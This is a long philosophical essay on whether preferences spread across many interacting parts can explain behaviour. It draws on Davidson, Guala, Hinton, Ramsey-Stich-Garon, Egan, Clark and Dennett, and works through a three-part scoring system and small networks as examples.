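# Whether a preference spread across many interacting parts can explain behaviour

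## What a distributed preference is and what explaining by preference requires

People often explain what someone did by citing a preference, such as when they say that she took the train because she dislikes flying. Economists use preferences to explain household spending, biologists to explain which shell a hermit crab keeps, and AI researchers to explain a language model's answers. In many of these systems, no single part has the preference. A household's taste in holidays, for example, need not be the taste of any of its members. A preference like this is a distributed preference in the broad sense. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether it explains what the system does or only summarises it.

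Even in the simple train example, her preference may not explain her choice, and no record of successful predictions would show this. Suppose she dislikes flying, and friends who know this predict her travel correctly year after year. On the day in question, however, her employer would pay only for rail, so she would have taken the train even if she loved flying. She had a reason to avoid the plane, but it wasn't why she took the train. The American philosopher Donald Davidson built his 1963 account of action around this difference between having a reason and acting for it. According to the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, he took an agent's reason to be a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind, together with the belief that this action is of that kind, and he held that such reasons cause actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert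 Davidson* explains that he made the causal claim because we may have many reasons for acting as we did, yet only one of them is the reason we acted, and only causation distinguishes it from the others.

A preference must do more than cause behaviour to explain it, as Davidson saw. Brewer retells his example of an exhausted climber who is desperate to be rid of the weight and danger of holding her partner on a rope. She realises that letting go would achieve this, and the realisation so unnerves her that her grip loosens and he falls. Her belief and desire caused the fall and gave her a reason to let go, but it would be misleading to say that she dropped him because she was fed up with holding him. Someone can therefore have a preference that does not explain their behaviour, either because it played no part in causing the behaviour, as with the traveller, or because it caused it in the wrong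 way, as with the climber.

### Preferences, values and goals

A preference is whatever it is in or about a system in virtue of which it ranks one option above another. This definition is deliberately broad. Mulligan, in *Is preference primitive?*, asks whether preference is a mental state, a disposition, an act, a theoretical construct or a purely behavioural phenomenon, and a narrower definition would assume an answer. On all of these views, preference is comparative. Preferring the train to the plane compares two options, whereas disliking flying evaluates only one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), either an individual or a collective may do the ranking.

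The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice alone, which would leave no inner state to look for. Guala uses an example of two diners in *Preferences* to show why that fails. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes both are open, and goes there too. They make the same choice despite opposite preferences, so an observer can infer a preference from a choice only by already knowing what the chooser believes. Guala concludes that a preference is a belief-dependent disposition, meaning that the system has causal properties that make it do a certain thing given certain beliefs and circumstances.

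A value is a lasting, general preference that bears on many different choices. Concern for the climate would be one if it affected how the traveller eats, votes and heats her flat as well as how she travels. A goal is an outcome that a system adjusts its behaviour to reach, as the traveller does when her train line floods and she finds a bus. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes how psychologists tell goals from habits. A rat learns where to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops running to the old spot after minimal training, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal, because a rat acting from habit would keep running there. A habit of taking trains would predict the traveller's next ten journeys as well as a goal would, and the predictions would differ only if something changed.

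Economists write preferences down as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. If the preferences are only a ranking, any numbers in the right order will do. Abel and Ho note that when preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the numbers have a little more structure, but multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding another constant still leaves the preferences unchanged. A ranking in the ordinary sense must be transitive: if A ranks above C and C above B, then A ranks above B.

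### Four kinds of encoding

The word "distributed" covers several arrangements, and the differences between them matter here. In a localised encoding, by contrast, one part stores one item. For example, a thermostat stores its target temperature only in the position of its dial, so turning the dial changes the target without altering the rest of the device.

In a distributed encoding, many parts together store each item, and each part also helps store other items. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) is the classic account of this idea for networks of simple, neuron-like units. In these networks, an item is a pattern of activity over a group of units. The network stores the pattern by very slightly changing a very large number of connection strengths, and each connection helps store many patterns. A pattern exists only while it is active, and the network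 re-creates it from a partial cue.

Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern is similar, so the network also begins to represent gorillas as liking onions. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further adjustments link the liking only to whatever distinguishes chimpanzees. Changing what the network has learned about one item therefore affects similar items, but more training can limit this effect.

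An item that spans many units need not be vague. Hinton and colleagues consider *n* units, each of which responds to any point inside its own zone of radius *r*, in a space of *k* dimensions. As a point moves along a line, the set of active units changes each time the point crosses the edge of a zone, and bigger zones put more edges in its way. The accuracy *a* of the whole code therefore grows as

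*a* ∝ *n* · *r*^(*k*−1).

In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit is less specific. This gain disappears when many points are close together. By the same logic, a system could represent an exact ranking even if each part represented it only coarsely.

Two different codes fit this description. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls the strategies behind them composition and superposition. To represent every combination of four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen units, one per coloured shape. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a green square by activating the units for "green" and "square". A dense code needs only four, because four on-off units have sixteen joint states, and all the coloured shapes then share the same units in superposition.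 A researcher can read the colour alone from the compositional code but generally not from the dense code, at least not with a linear probe. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations (the numbers that a network's units take while it processes an input), fitted to predict some quantity. A probe can also succeed when the code has no matching feature. Olah points out that a probe for "red" would work perfectly on the local code, although that code has no feature for red.

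The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, that superposition is the essence of distribution. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports from his later work that superposition comes in degrees, because a given part may help to store few items or many. In the extreme case, holographic encoding, every part carries something of every item, so damage blurs every item without deleting any. A hologram records a three-dimensional scene on a plate, and a large enough fragment of the plate still yields the scene at lower resolution, though Closer to Truth's *Pribram's Holonomic Brain Theory* cautions that "every fragment contains the whole" is an analogy and does not guarantee every detail. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, contrasted this fully distributed picture of memory with its opposite, one neuron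 for each concept, and called both extreme. Hinton and colleagues took a less extreme view than the holographic one, placing distributed patterns inside separate modules, with mental images in one and sentence structures in another.

The remaining case is an emergent preference, a ranking that the whole system shows but no part represents, and that arises from how the parts interact. Guala gives the example of a family in which Vince prefers the mountains and Margie the sea. To keep everyone happy, the family spends half its holidays in each. An economist studying the household would see sea and mountain resorts as perfect complements, goods that go together in fixed proportion, even though they are not complements for Vince or for Margie.

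An argument against one of these arrangements may not count against the others. If damage to one brain area removes one ability and spares the rest, that is evidence against holographic storage across the whole brain, but it is expected if storage is distributed within modules. Artificial networks also vary in how specific the effects of damage are. LibreTexts describes an experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem and then made versions that each lacked one of its sixteen hidden units, the units between input and output. The more local the missing unit's function, the more severe and specific the deficit was. The objection that one item can't be changed without disturbing others applies to overlapping storage, but not to Vince's family, which could change its preference by changing a rule. The objection that nothing in the system represents the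 ranking applies to the family, but not to a network with a stable pattern of activity for each item.

### The three-part chooser

A part, or subsystem, is any component with its own inputs and outputs, such as a neuron, a brain area, a network layer, an ant or an AI agent. A small artificial system with three parts gives a precise example of the emergent case. Each part scores options A, B and C, and the system adds the scores and selects the option with the highest total.

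| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Part 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | B, C, A |
| Part 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | C, A, B |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 8 | A, C, B |

The system ranks A over C over B, although no part has that ranking. The parts also don't matter equally to the ranking. Without part 2, it stays the same, with totals of 9 for A, 5 for C and 3 for B. Without part 1, C wins with 8, and A and B tie at 4. Without part 3, B wins with 7, against 5 for A and 3 for C. Removing a part can therefore leave the preference intact or replace it with another, so the preference is not holographic.

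The system's ranking also depends on more than the parts' rankings. Doubling all of part 1's scores, to 10, 6 and 0, doesn't change part 1's preference for A over B over C. But the totals become 14, 10 and 8, so the system now ranks B above C. A description of what the system prefers therefore has to include how the scores combine and how much each part's scores weigh.

### Three things "explains" can mean

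Someone who says that the system took A because it prefers A may mean only that the preference predicts new choices. For example, an observer who knows the ranking can predict that the system will take C if A is unavailable. This claim is useful but weak, because a preference can predict behaviour it didn't produce, as when the traveller's dislike of flying predicted a journey that her employer's rule produced.

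A stronger claim is that changing the preference would change the choice. For Woodward (1997), a good explanation answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions. It shows how the outcome would have varied with the conditions, as well as why it was to be expected. According to Guala, preferences meet this standard, since Tony's preference explains both why he usually dines at Vesuvio and why he would go elsewhere if Vesuvio charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza.

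Testing such a claim requires an intervention, in which someone changes one variable from outside to see what else changes as a result. Hitchcock and Woodward require that the intervention affect the outcome only through the variable meant to explain it. A course that cured the traveller's dislike of flying would meet this requirement, but not if it came with a free rail pass, which could itself change how the traveller chose to travel. In the chooser, cutting part 3's score for A from 4 to 2 lowers A's total to 7, and the system takes C. Researchers use steering on artificial neural networks, adding a chosen direction to the activations to see how the output changes.

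The third claim is about how the choice came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* surveys mechanistic accounts, on which an explanation identifies a system's components and shows how they work together to produce the outcome. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how. In the chooser, the parts score the options, and the system adds the scores and picks the option with the highest total. Saying that the system prefers A doesn't describe any of these steps.

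Guala accepts the limitation. In Molière's joke a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, and a preference is no better than the doctor's virtue if the question is how the choice happened. But it can do something that the mechanism cannot. After a bout of food poisoning Tony refuses pepperoni pizza on three occasions, first from a gut feeling, then because he remembers being ill and decides against it, and finally from habit. The three refusals have three different mechanisms, and what unites them is that Tony would rather not eat pepperoni pizza. (A habit counts here as one of the things that can underlie a preference, so Guala's preferences include more than goals.)

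How much mechanism an explanation needs is disputed. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carl Craver therefore regards the model as a "mechanism sketch", while his critics reply that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation. A preference described without reference to any parts is hardly even a sketch by Craver's standard, though on his critics' view the omission might be a merit.

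### Four positions and three questions

There are four positions on whether a distributed preference can explain behaviour. The first is that a preference explains behaviour only if it is functionally discrete, meaning that the system can gain, lose or activate it while its other states stay the same. The second is that a stable pattern of choice is enough, whatever produces it. The third is that the distributed state itself causes the choice, even though its parts also serve other states. The fourth is that only the parts and their interactions explain the choice, and the preference of the whole is a summary.

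Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can change the preference without changing anything else. The thermostat's dial makes this possible, and in the network that learned about chimpanzees it is difficult but not impossible. Another question is whether the parts produce a single ranking. The chooser's three parts do when the system adds their scores, but under pairwise majority vote they put A over B, B over C and C over A. A third question is whether any fact settles which ranking a system has. Tony and Vincent walked into the same restaurant even though they had opposite preferences, and a language model can adopt different personas, each with its own pattern of choices.

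## The view that only a discrete inner state can explain

The traveller who took the train disliked flying, but that was not why she took it. A person can therefore have a desire that plays no part in a particular action. The simplest way to allow for this is to suppose that each desire is a separate state, active on some occasions and inactive on others. If explanation requires such a state, a preference spread over parts that also serve other preferences cannot explain behaviour. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) make the strongest case for this conclusion in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*.

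Connectionism models thought with networks like the one that learned about chimpanzees and onions. Folk psychology is philosophers' name for the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by what they believe and want. Eliminativism here is the claim that beliefs and desires do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

### Propositional modularity

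Ramsey and colleagues treat folk psychology as a theory that posits beliefs, desires and similar states. They find three claims in it, which they together call propositional modularity. The first is that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, so a person can gain, lose or use one on its own. The second is that they have meanings, as when someone believes that the train will be late. The third is that they cause other beliefs and desires and, eventually, behaviour.

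The evidence for discreteness is what people find natural to say. Suppose Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. Anyone can understand this. Henry couldn't have had the belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators, and learning where the keys are may lead him to other beliefs. But once he has that background knowledge, he can gain or lose this one belief on its own.

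In another case, Alice goes to her office. She wanted to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, and she believed she could do both there. Either desire could have caused her to go. On the everyday view, it is an empirical question whether only one of them did or both, and the desire to send email may have played no part. But if she had not wanted to see her assistant, that desire might have become active and caused her to go anyway.

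The same can happen in reasoning. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

Most models of memory before connectionism fitted this view. In a semantic network, for example, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the others. It also makes sense to ask which nodes a search activated, since a search can finish without reaching some of them, such as the node for the proposition that cats have paws.

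### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network for comparison, Network A, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to classify ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". Eight inputs coded the subject and the other eight coded the rest, so "Dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111. Backpropagation, a standard learning procedure, adjusted the connection strengths and the biases (numbers added to each unit's input) until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 connections and five biases, so 73 numbers store all sixteen propositions.

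When the network receives the code for "Dogs have fur", many of these numbers contribute to the answer, and each also contributes to the answers about other propositions. No part of the network is active only when it uses the information that dogs have fur, or inactive because it isn't using the information about cats' paws. In the semantic network, there is a fact about which item a search used, even if nobody knows it. Ramsey and colleagues argue that the same question makes no sense for Network A, because nothing would make one answer right and another wrong.

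They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be an extra node. Networks A and B differed in many places, and the differences did not correspond systematically to the added proposition. Training on a few more or fewer propositions would produce another network, as different from A and B as they are from each other.

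This leads to a second argument, about generalisation. Psychologists want to say things that hold for everyone who believes that dogs have fur, which requires those believers to have something in common. Networks A and B both store this information, and so could indefinitely many others. But according to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks share no feature that connectionist theory can describe and that would support a general law. From the modeller's point of view, they form a "chaotically disjunctive set".

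The second argument is less secure than the first. It generalises from two small networks to all possible ones, and it depends on which descriptions count as shared features. Both networks give a high output when they receive the code for "Dogs have fur", but describing this shared behaviour does not explain how their weights produce it.

### A conditional conclusion

Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if networks of this kind are the right account of human memory, then beliefs do not exist. They did not argue that the networks are the right account, and thought it too early to tell. The claim covers only networks that store information in a distributed way, have hidden units with no natural reading as symbols, and compete with other psychological theories. A network that merely showed how a brain implements a semantic network would leave the semantic network's discrete beliefs in place.

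Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can also reverse the argument and conclude that human memory is not such a network. Ramsey and colleagues expected Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, both critics of connectionism, to welcome the argument for that reason. *Belief and cognitive architecture* (1992) describes how Fodor used the plausibility of symbol-processing models to defend beliefs, while Stich and Ramsey used connectionism to attack them.

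Even a false theory may be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that they don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues think that whether beliefs are more like planets or like phlogiston, which turned out not to exist, depends on how different the new theory's states are from the old ones. They admit that this is a judgement call.

The complaint that Networks A and B are toys does not refute the thesis, because the thesis is conditional. Critics doubted that such networks could store thousands of propositions or draw inferences, and pointed out that Henry can learn where his keys are by being told once, whereas the network needs retraining. Ramsey and colleagues could answer part of this. Network A's training did not include "Cats have legs" or "Cats have scales", yet it correctly classified the first as true and the second as false. But even if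 the critics are right that people's memories don't work like this, they have shown only that the "if" clause is false, which does not refute the conditional.

### Where a discrete belief might be hiding

In more serious objections, critics accept that memory might be such a network but look for discrete beliefs inside it. These beliefs might, for example, be stored in a code that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that someone inspecting the memory could hardly tell where the sentence is. Yet a person who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave all the others intact. Networks might store propositions in a similarly hidden but separable way.

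Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such a code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they reply that the critic has to show that one is likely. Their case therefore depends partly on whether later experiments find hidden codes. That a network's weights look mixed up is only weak evidence against such a code, since the word processor's memory would look mixed up too.

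A second candidate is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. "Dogs have fur" produced the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 in Network A's four hidden units, and these values define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, so perhaps the point is the belief. The objection is that beliefs last, while the pattern exists only when the network has the relevant input. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. A person also has many beliefs at once, but the network has at most one pattern at a time.

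The third candidate is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Dispositions last even when nothing triggers them. A sugar cube, for example, is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Ramsey and colleagues accept that the network's dispositions endure but deny that they are discrete. In Network A, the same weights underlie the dispositions to respond to different propositions. If Clouseau's memory were like this, nothing would distinguish his using the belief about the train from his using the belief about the hotel.

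These replies reject patterns because they don't last and dispositions because they aren't separable. They assume that a single kind of state must both last and be separable. A defender of beliefs could instead say that a belief is a disposition when the person isn't using it and a pattern when they are.

### From beliefs to preferences

Ramsey and colleagues say that their argument extends straightforwardly to desires and all other attitudes of this kind. The network's inputs could code pairs of options, and its output could be 1 for taking the first option and 0 for the second. The same 73 numbers would then store sixteen preferences, and it would make just as little sense to ask which preference had produced a given choice.

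But preferences are comparisons, and comparisons constrain one another. The three-part chooser, with totals of 9, 7 and 8, ranks A over C over B. Cutting part 1's score for A from 5 to 3.5 lowers A's total to 7.5, which reverses the preference for A over C and leaves the other two comparisons unchanged. No change to the scores could reverse only the preference for A over B, because the chooser would then prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, which is not a ranking. So even a system that stored every score separately, each with its own label, could not have fully discrete preferences between pairs. It is reasonable to demand discreteness only of whatever the comparisons come from, such as how much the system values each option.

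Desires can also cause an action together, and then it is better to ask how much each contributed than which one caused it. Perhaps Alice would not have left the house for the email alone or the assistant alone, but did for both. In the chooser, A beats C by one point because part 1 contributes plus five, part 2 minus three and part 3 minus one. These contributions are definite, although no part holds the system's ranking.

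The extent of the argument's threat also depends on what a preference is. If brains turned out to contain no discrete desires, that would be a problem for explanations like Davidson's, but not for Guala's account of preferences as dispositions.

### Fodor's demand for explicit symbols

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor required more than discrete inner states, because he held that people think in an inner language. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, explains that on this account, believing that Clinton is a Democrat means standing in a particular computational relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. A desire would be a different relation to an inner sentence. When a belief or desire takes part in a mental process, a symbol with the same content must take part too. If Alice's desire to send email led her to act, an inner sentence about sending email was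 part of the process that led to her action.

Fodor required a mental sentence for only some of a person's beliefs. Someone who has never wondered whether Alice's office is smaller than France will agree at once that it is, and it would be strange if a sentence to that effect had already been stored in their head. Egan reports that Fodor separated core cases, which are "episodes in mental processes", from derivative ones. Only the core cases need explicit symbols. A belief that a person holds but isn't using is derivative, and requires only a disposition.

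This exception matters a great deal for preferences and values, which people have most of the time without using. The traveller's concern for the climate would need no symbol of its own until it entered a decision about a particular journey. Egan objects that defenders of symbols had not explained how such a dormant belief comes to take part in a mental process, and so had no account of dormant beliefs. Both sides therefore need dispositions, and Egan sees no reason to require connectionists to give a single account of used and unused beliefs when their opponents don't have one. Dennett's chess program also challenges the core cases, because it seemed to want its queen out early although nothing in its code stated that aim.

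### Does everyday explanation assume any architecture?

The whole argument depends on folk psychology making a claim that a network could refute. Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to connectionism, agreed that particular beliefs must cause particular actions but denied that each belief needs a separate state. As Stich explains in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. If someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number, she would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but she would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. The test correctly counts only the first belief as a cause, and nobody has to find either belief in her head to apply it.

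Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose that the train belief led him to his conclusion and the hotel belief did nothing. Without the train belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the train belief was then not a cause, although it was the one he used. The same problem arises in Alice's case and in any other case with a backup cause. A defender of the test could ask instead what Clouseau would have concluded without the train belief *if the hotel belief had stayed idle*. But this version assumes that there is a definite fact about whether Clouseau's hotel belief is idle, and Ramsey and colleagues deny that there are such facts about networks like A.

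In the same paper Stich gave up a different part of the argument. Moving from "folk psychology is badly wrong" to "there are no beliefs" requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If a word refers only to things that fit almost everything the theory says about them, a few mistakes could imply that nearly anything does not exist, but if it can refer to things that the theory gets very wrong, phlogiston might turn out to exist, as oxygen. Stich came to think that when a theory is seriously mistaken, there is often no fact about whether its terms refer. The eliminativist's claim would then be neither true nor false. This does not affect the problem about Alice, because one can doubt that there is a fact about which desire moved her without taking a view on whether desires exist.

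Egan locates the mistake earlier, in the inference that a network's representation of a proposition causes nothing because no separate part of the network represents that proposition. The inference assumes that a representation must be a separate part to be a cause, and Ramsey and colleagues do not argue for this. She adds that something can be discrete in one science without being discrete in the science below it. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a definite role in genetics even if biochemists have no use for the complex structure that realises it. The example is a poor one, since geneticists had traced the disease to a single changed letter of DNA well before 1995. Egan also cites better support, a very simple network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel in which a modeller can add or delete a single representation even though its storage is distributed.

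Her own view, which she calls minimalism, is that folk psychology treats beliefs and desires as inner causes but makes no assumptions about what they consist of. By the age of six or seven, children can explain people's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about cognitive architecture. Adults largely agree about who believes what while knowing almost nothing about how brains store beliefs. This is good evidence that people don't need a theory of architecture to explain one another, but weaker evidence that their explanations assume nothing about it, because people can rely on assumptions they have never considered.

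In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Radu Bogdan poses a dilemma for eliminativists. He argues that propositional modularity may require only that some architecture implements beliefs and desires, as paper transactions implement exchanges of money. Common sense may well assume that much, but networks do not refute it. Or propositional modularity may require the architecture itself to come in discrete, meaningful pieces. Networks could refute that, but Bogdan sees no good evidence that common sense assumes it. Introspection doesn't help, since he finds that his own spontaneous thinking is mostly a loose flow of half-formed ideas, which would favour connectionism if it were evidence about architecture.

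In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark holds that it is a mistake to look for beliefs in parts of a person, because everyday explanations describe the skills, knowledge and motives of whole agents. A friend's false belief that a ten o'clock film begins at eleven explains why she is late, even if the belief depends on many scattered and partly conflicting stores of information. He compares folk psychology to a thermometer, which detects a fever without revealing the illness, and he does not count this as a defect. Clark's *Beyond Eliminativism* adds that a good higher-level description may group together mechanisms that differ physically, even if it picks out no discrete state in any of them. This answers the argument that networks storing the same item have nothing in common. Guala made the same point about Tony's three refusals of pepperoni pizza. A description of the network could therefore supplement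 an explanation that cites beliefs, without competing with it, by showing how the believer works.

Finding a discrete state would not be enough to establish a preference. Clark describes a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which each organism had one network that produced actions and another that rated situations as good or bad. The ratings helped adjust the organism's behaviour. Early in the population's evolution, the rating networks scored nearness to predators as bad. Later some scored it as good, but those organisms still did well for a time, because by then their action networks moved them away from predators so quickly that the mistaken ratings did little harm. A researcher who looked only at the rating network would have found a separate, readable evaluation and wrongly predicted that the organism would stay near predators.

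Clark and Egan both think that what is inside makes a difference. Clark imagines discovering that a person is a giant look-up table, with a ready-made output for every possible sequence of inputs. We could not then say that a memory of last year caused what the person did today. Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a human because Martian scientists control its limbs and speech remotely. We could easily predict its behaviour from beliefs and desires, but these would not be the robot's own. When we explain behaviour in everyday terms, we therefore assume something about its inner causes, though much less than a separate symbol for every desire.

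Alice's case is still a difficulty for this modest view. People expect to be able to say which desire took her to the office, so something about her must differ between a day when she went because of the email and a day when she went because of the assistant. Nothing in Network A could differ in this way, because the network goes from input to output in a single pass through the same weights. A larger network might reach a decision through a series of activation patterns, and a pattern for sending email might occur in the series on one day and not on the other. The two desires would then be active separately, even though the same weights stored both. This vindicates the everyday explanation only if someone can identify such a pattern and show that Alice's decision depended on it.

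## The view that a stable pattern of choice is enough

In *Brainstorms*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) recalls how the designer of one chess program criticised a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett calls the tendency an emergent property, in an innocent sense, of the program's computations. On this view, the pattern in the program's play is enough for it to have the preference, and it needs no discrete state of the kind that Ramsey and colleagues failed to find in Network A.

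Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, prefers to say that the program wants its queen out early, and he reports the philosopher Robert Cummins's sketch of how this could happen. Suppose the program prefers to move its less valuable pieces first, but also prefers aggressive moves. Early in a game, the less valuable pieces can make few aggressive moves, so the more valuable ones tend to come out. Neither rule mentions the queen or the opening. Someone with the full code and enough time could work out the program's move in any position, but only one move at a time. The code has no line about exposed queens or how an opponent could take advantage of them. A program with quite different rules might have the same weakness, and the designer's remark would be just as true of it.

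### The intentional stance

Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it believes and wants, and expects it to do what would satisfy its wants if its beliefs were true. The design stance relies on how the system is meant to work, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The physical stance uses only the system's physical state and the laws of physics. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) trusts the physical stance most and the intentional stance least when they disagree. But the physical stance is seldom practical. Anyone can predict that a person will duck if a brick flies at them, but nobody could do it by tracing photons from the brick to the eye and signals from there to the muscles.

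Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell is on if exactly three of its eight neighbours were on, keeps its state if exactly two were, and is otherwise off. Some arrangement of cells would work as a general-purpose computer, so it could be set up to play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-copying machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across with millimetre-wide cells. The rule predicts every cell perfectly. An observer who realises that the machine is playing chess can instead predict White's next move by working out the best one, without following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. This shortcut is less reliable, because the program may play badly and stray cells may break the machine. Even in ordinary chess, according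 to Dennett, the intentional stance usually rules out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves.

The observer also needs a scheme for reading arrangements of cells as chess moves. If the scheme had to be as long as the record of the cells, the chess would come from the scheme rather than the machine. Partly for this reason, Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's, under which a physical system really has a pattern only if a short program can compute the interpretation.

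### Real patterns and compression

Dennett's own test for whether a pattern is real comes from a simpler case. He printed frames of 900 dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on, and added random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, a sender can save bits by describing the stripes and listing the dots that don't fit. In the noisiest frame, the list is so long that this saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can find it. Giving each frame its own name doesn't count as a shorter description, because naming every possible frame would require names 900 bits long.

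The same test works for choices. Suppose noise affects the scores in the three-part chooser, so that it sometimes takes an option with a lower total. An experimenter offers it two of the three options at a time, 1,000 times, and sends the results to a colleague who already knows which pairs were offered. The full record takes 1,000 bits, one for each choice. If the ranking A over C over B fits 950 of the choices, the experimenter can instead send the ranking and a list of the 50 exceptions. Identifying one choice out of 1,000 takes ten bits, so the list takes 500 bits. If the ranking and the instructions for using it take another 100, the total is 600 bits. This is shorter than the full record, so the preference is real by Dennett's test, even though the ranking is wrong about one choice in twenty. With 90 exceptions this method would save nothing, but a more efficient way of coding the list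 would still save some bits.

The ranking also gives the colleague a way to bet on the next choice. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the same data using different patterns, one simple and one more exact. In the chooser's case, suppose that 40 of the 50 exceptions are the only choices it made within a second of the previous one. A rule that reverses the ranking for hurried choices might cost 60 more bits, but only ten exceptions would remain, and the total would fall to 260. Dennett denies that this would make the simpler pattern an illusion, since anyone who used it and allowed for its error rate would still win money. By contrast, nobody has got rich by betting on astrology's patterns, only by selling them. He expects neuroscience to predict much of what looks like noise in people's choices, but a description of every neuron would be the equivalent of sending the frame dot by dot.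 (Two observers might also fit conflicting preferences to the same choices, which is a further problem.)

A system's choices can be orderly even if none of its parts contains a ranking. Fodor, who held that only explicit inner symbols could produce such order, would expect the pattern to exist in pure form in the head and to pick up noise on the way out. Dennett made his stripes that way, but he made another set of frames by almost the opposite process. He scattered black dots around five centres, so that they thinned out gradually on either side. He then placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random on the frame, changed every dot in it to the majority colour, and repeated this many times. Bars with sharp edges appeared, though the first frame had contained none. The chooser's ranking similarly arises from scores that the system combines.

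Dennett and his fellow philosopher Paul Churchland think that language sharpens people's desires in much the same way. The brain's processes are complex and many-dimensional, but people have to report them in separate words, which makes what they report look more definite than it is. If so, Alice may sincerely say that she went to the office for the email when nothing in her was that clear-cut. This would explain why people expect an answer about which desire moved her even if there isn't one. However, this is only a suggestion, and the frames illustrate it but are not evidence for it.

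Under Dennett's test, whether a weak preference counts as real can depend on how many choices are recorded. If the chooser's ranking fitted only 600 of 1,000 choices, even the most efficient list of exceptions would take about 965 bits, and adding the ranking would make the description longer than the full record. With 10,000 choices and the same rate of exceptions, the list would take about 9,700 bits and the whole description about 9,800, which is shorter than the full record. The preference would then count as real, although the system had not changed. A defender can avoid this result by applying the test to what the system would do in any number of choices, including choices it is never offered.

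### Preferences as dispositions

On a dispositional account, a preference is a standing tendency to choose in certain ways in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle called tendencies that show themselves in many ways "multi-track" dispositions, and Dennett argues that a computer program is just a very complicated specification of one. He imagines that researchers discover all of Mary's psychological processes and build a robot, Ruth, that copies them. They give another robot, Sally, an equivalent program that computes differently. Sally's delays and slips may not match Mary's, but the researchers can use Mary's beliefs and desires to predict what Sally will do just as well as they can predict what Ruth will do. Dennett therefore holds that Sally shares Mary's beliefs, even though she works differently.

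The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions that typically go with believing it, including dispositions to feel and think in certain ways as well as to act. Someone may have many of them and lack many others, as some people with implicit biases do, and then it isn't quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they don't. He treats desire similarly. A sudden craving for cake that is connected to nothing else the person thinks or does is not a full desire. Preferences can therefore come in degrees, which suits systems whose parts often disagree. But an ant colony or a household presumably has no feelings of its own, so on this account it could have at most part of what makes up a person's desire.

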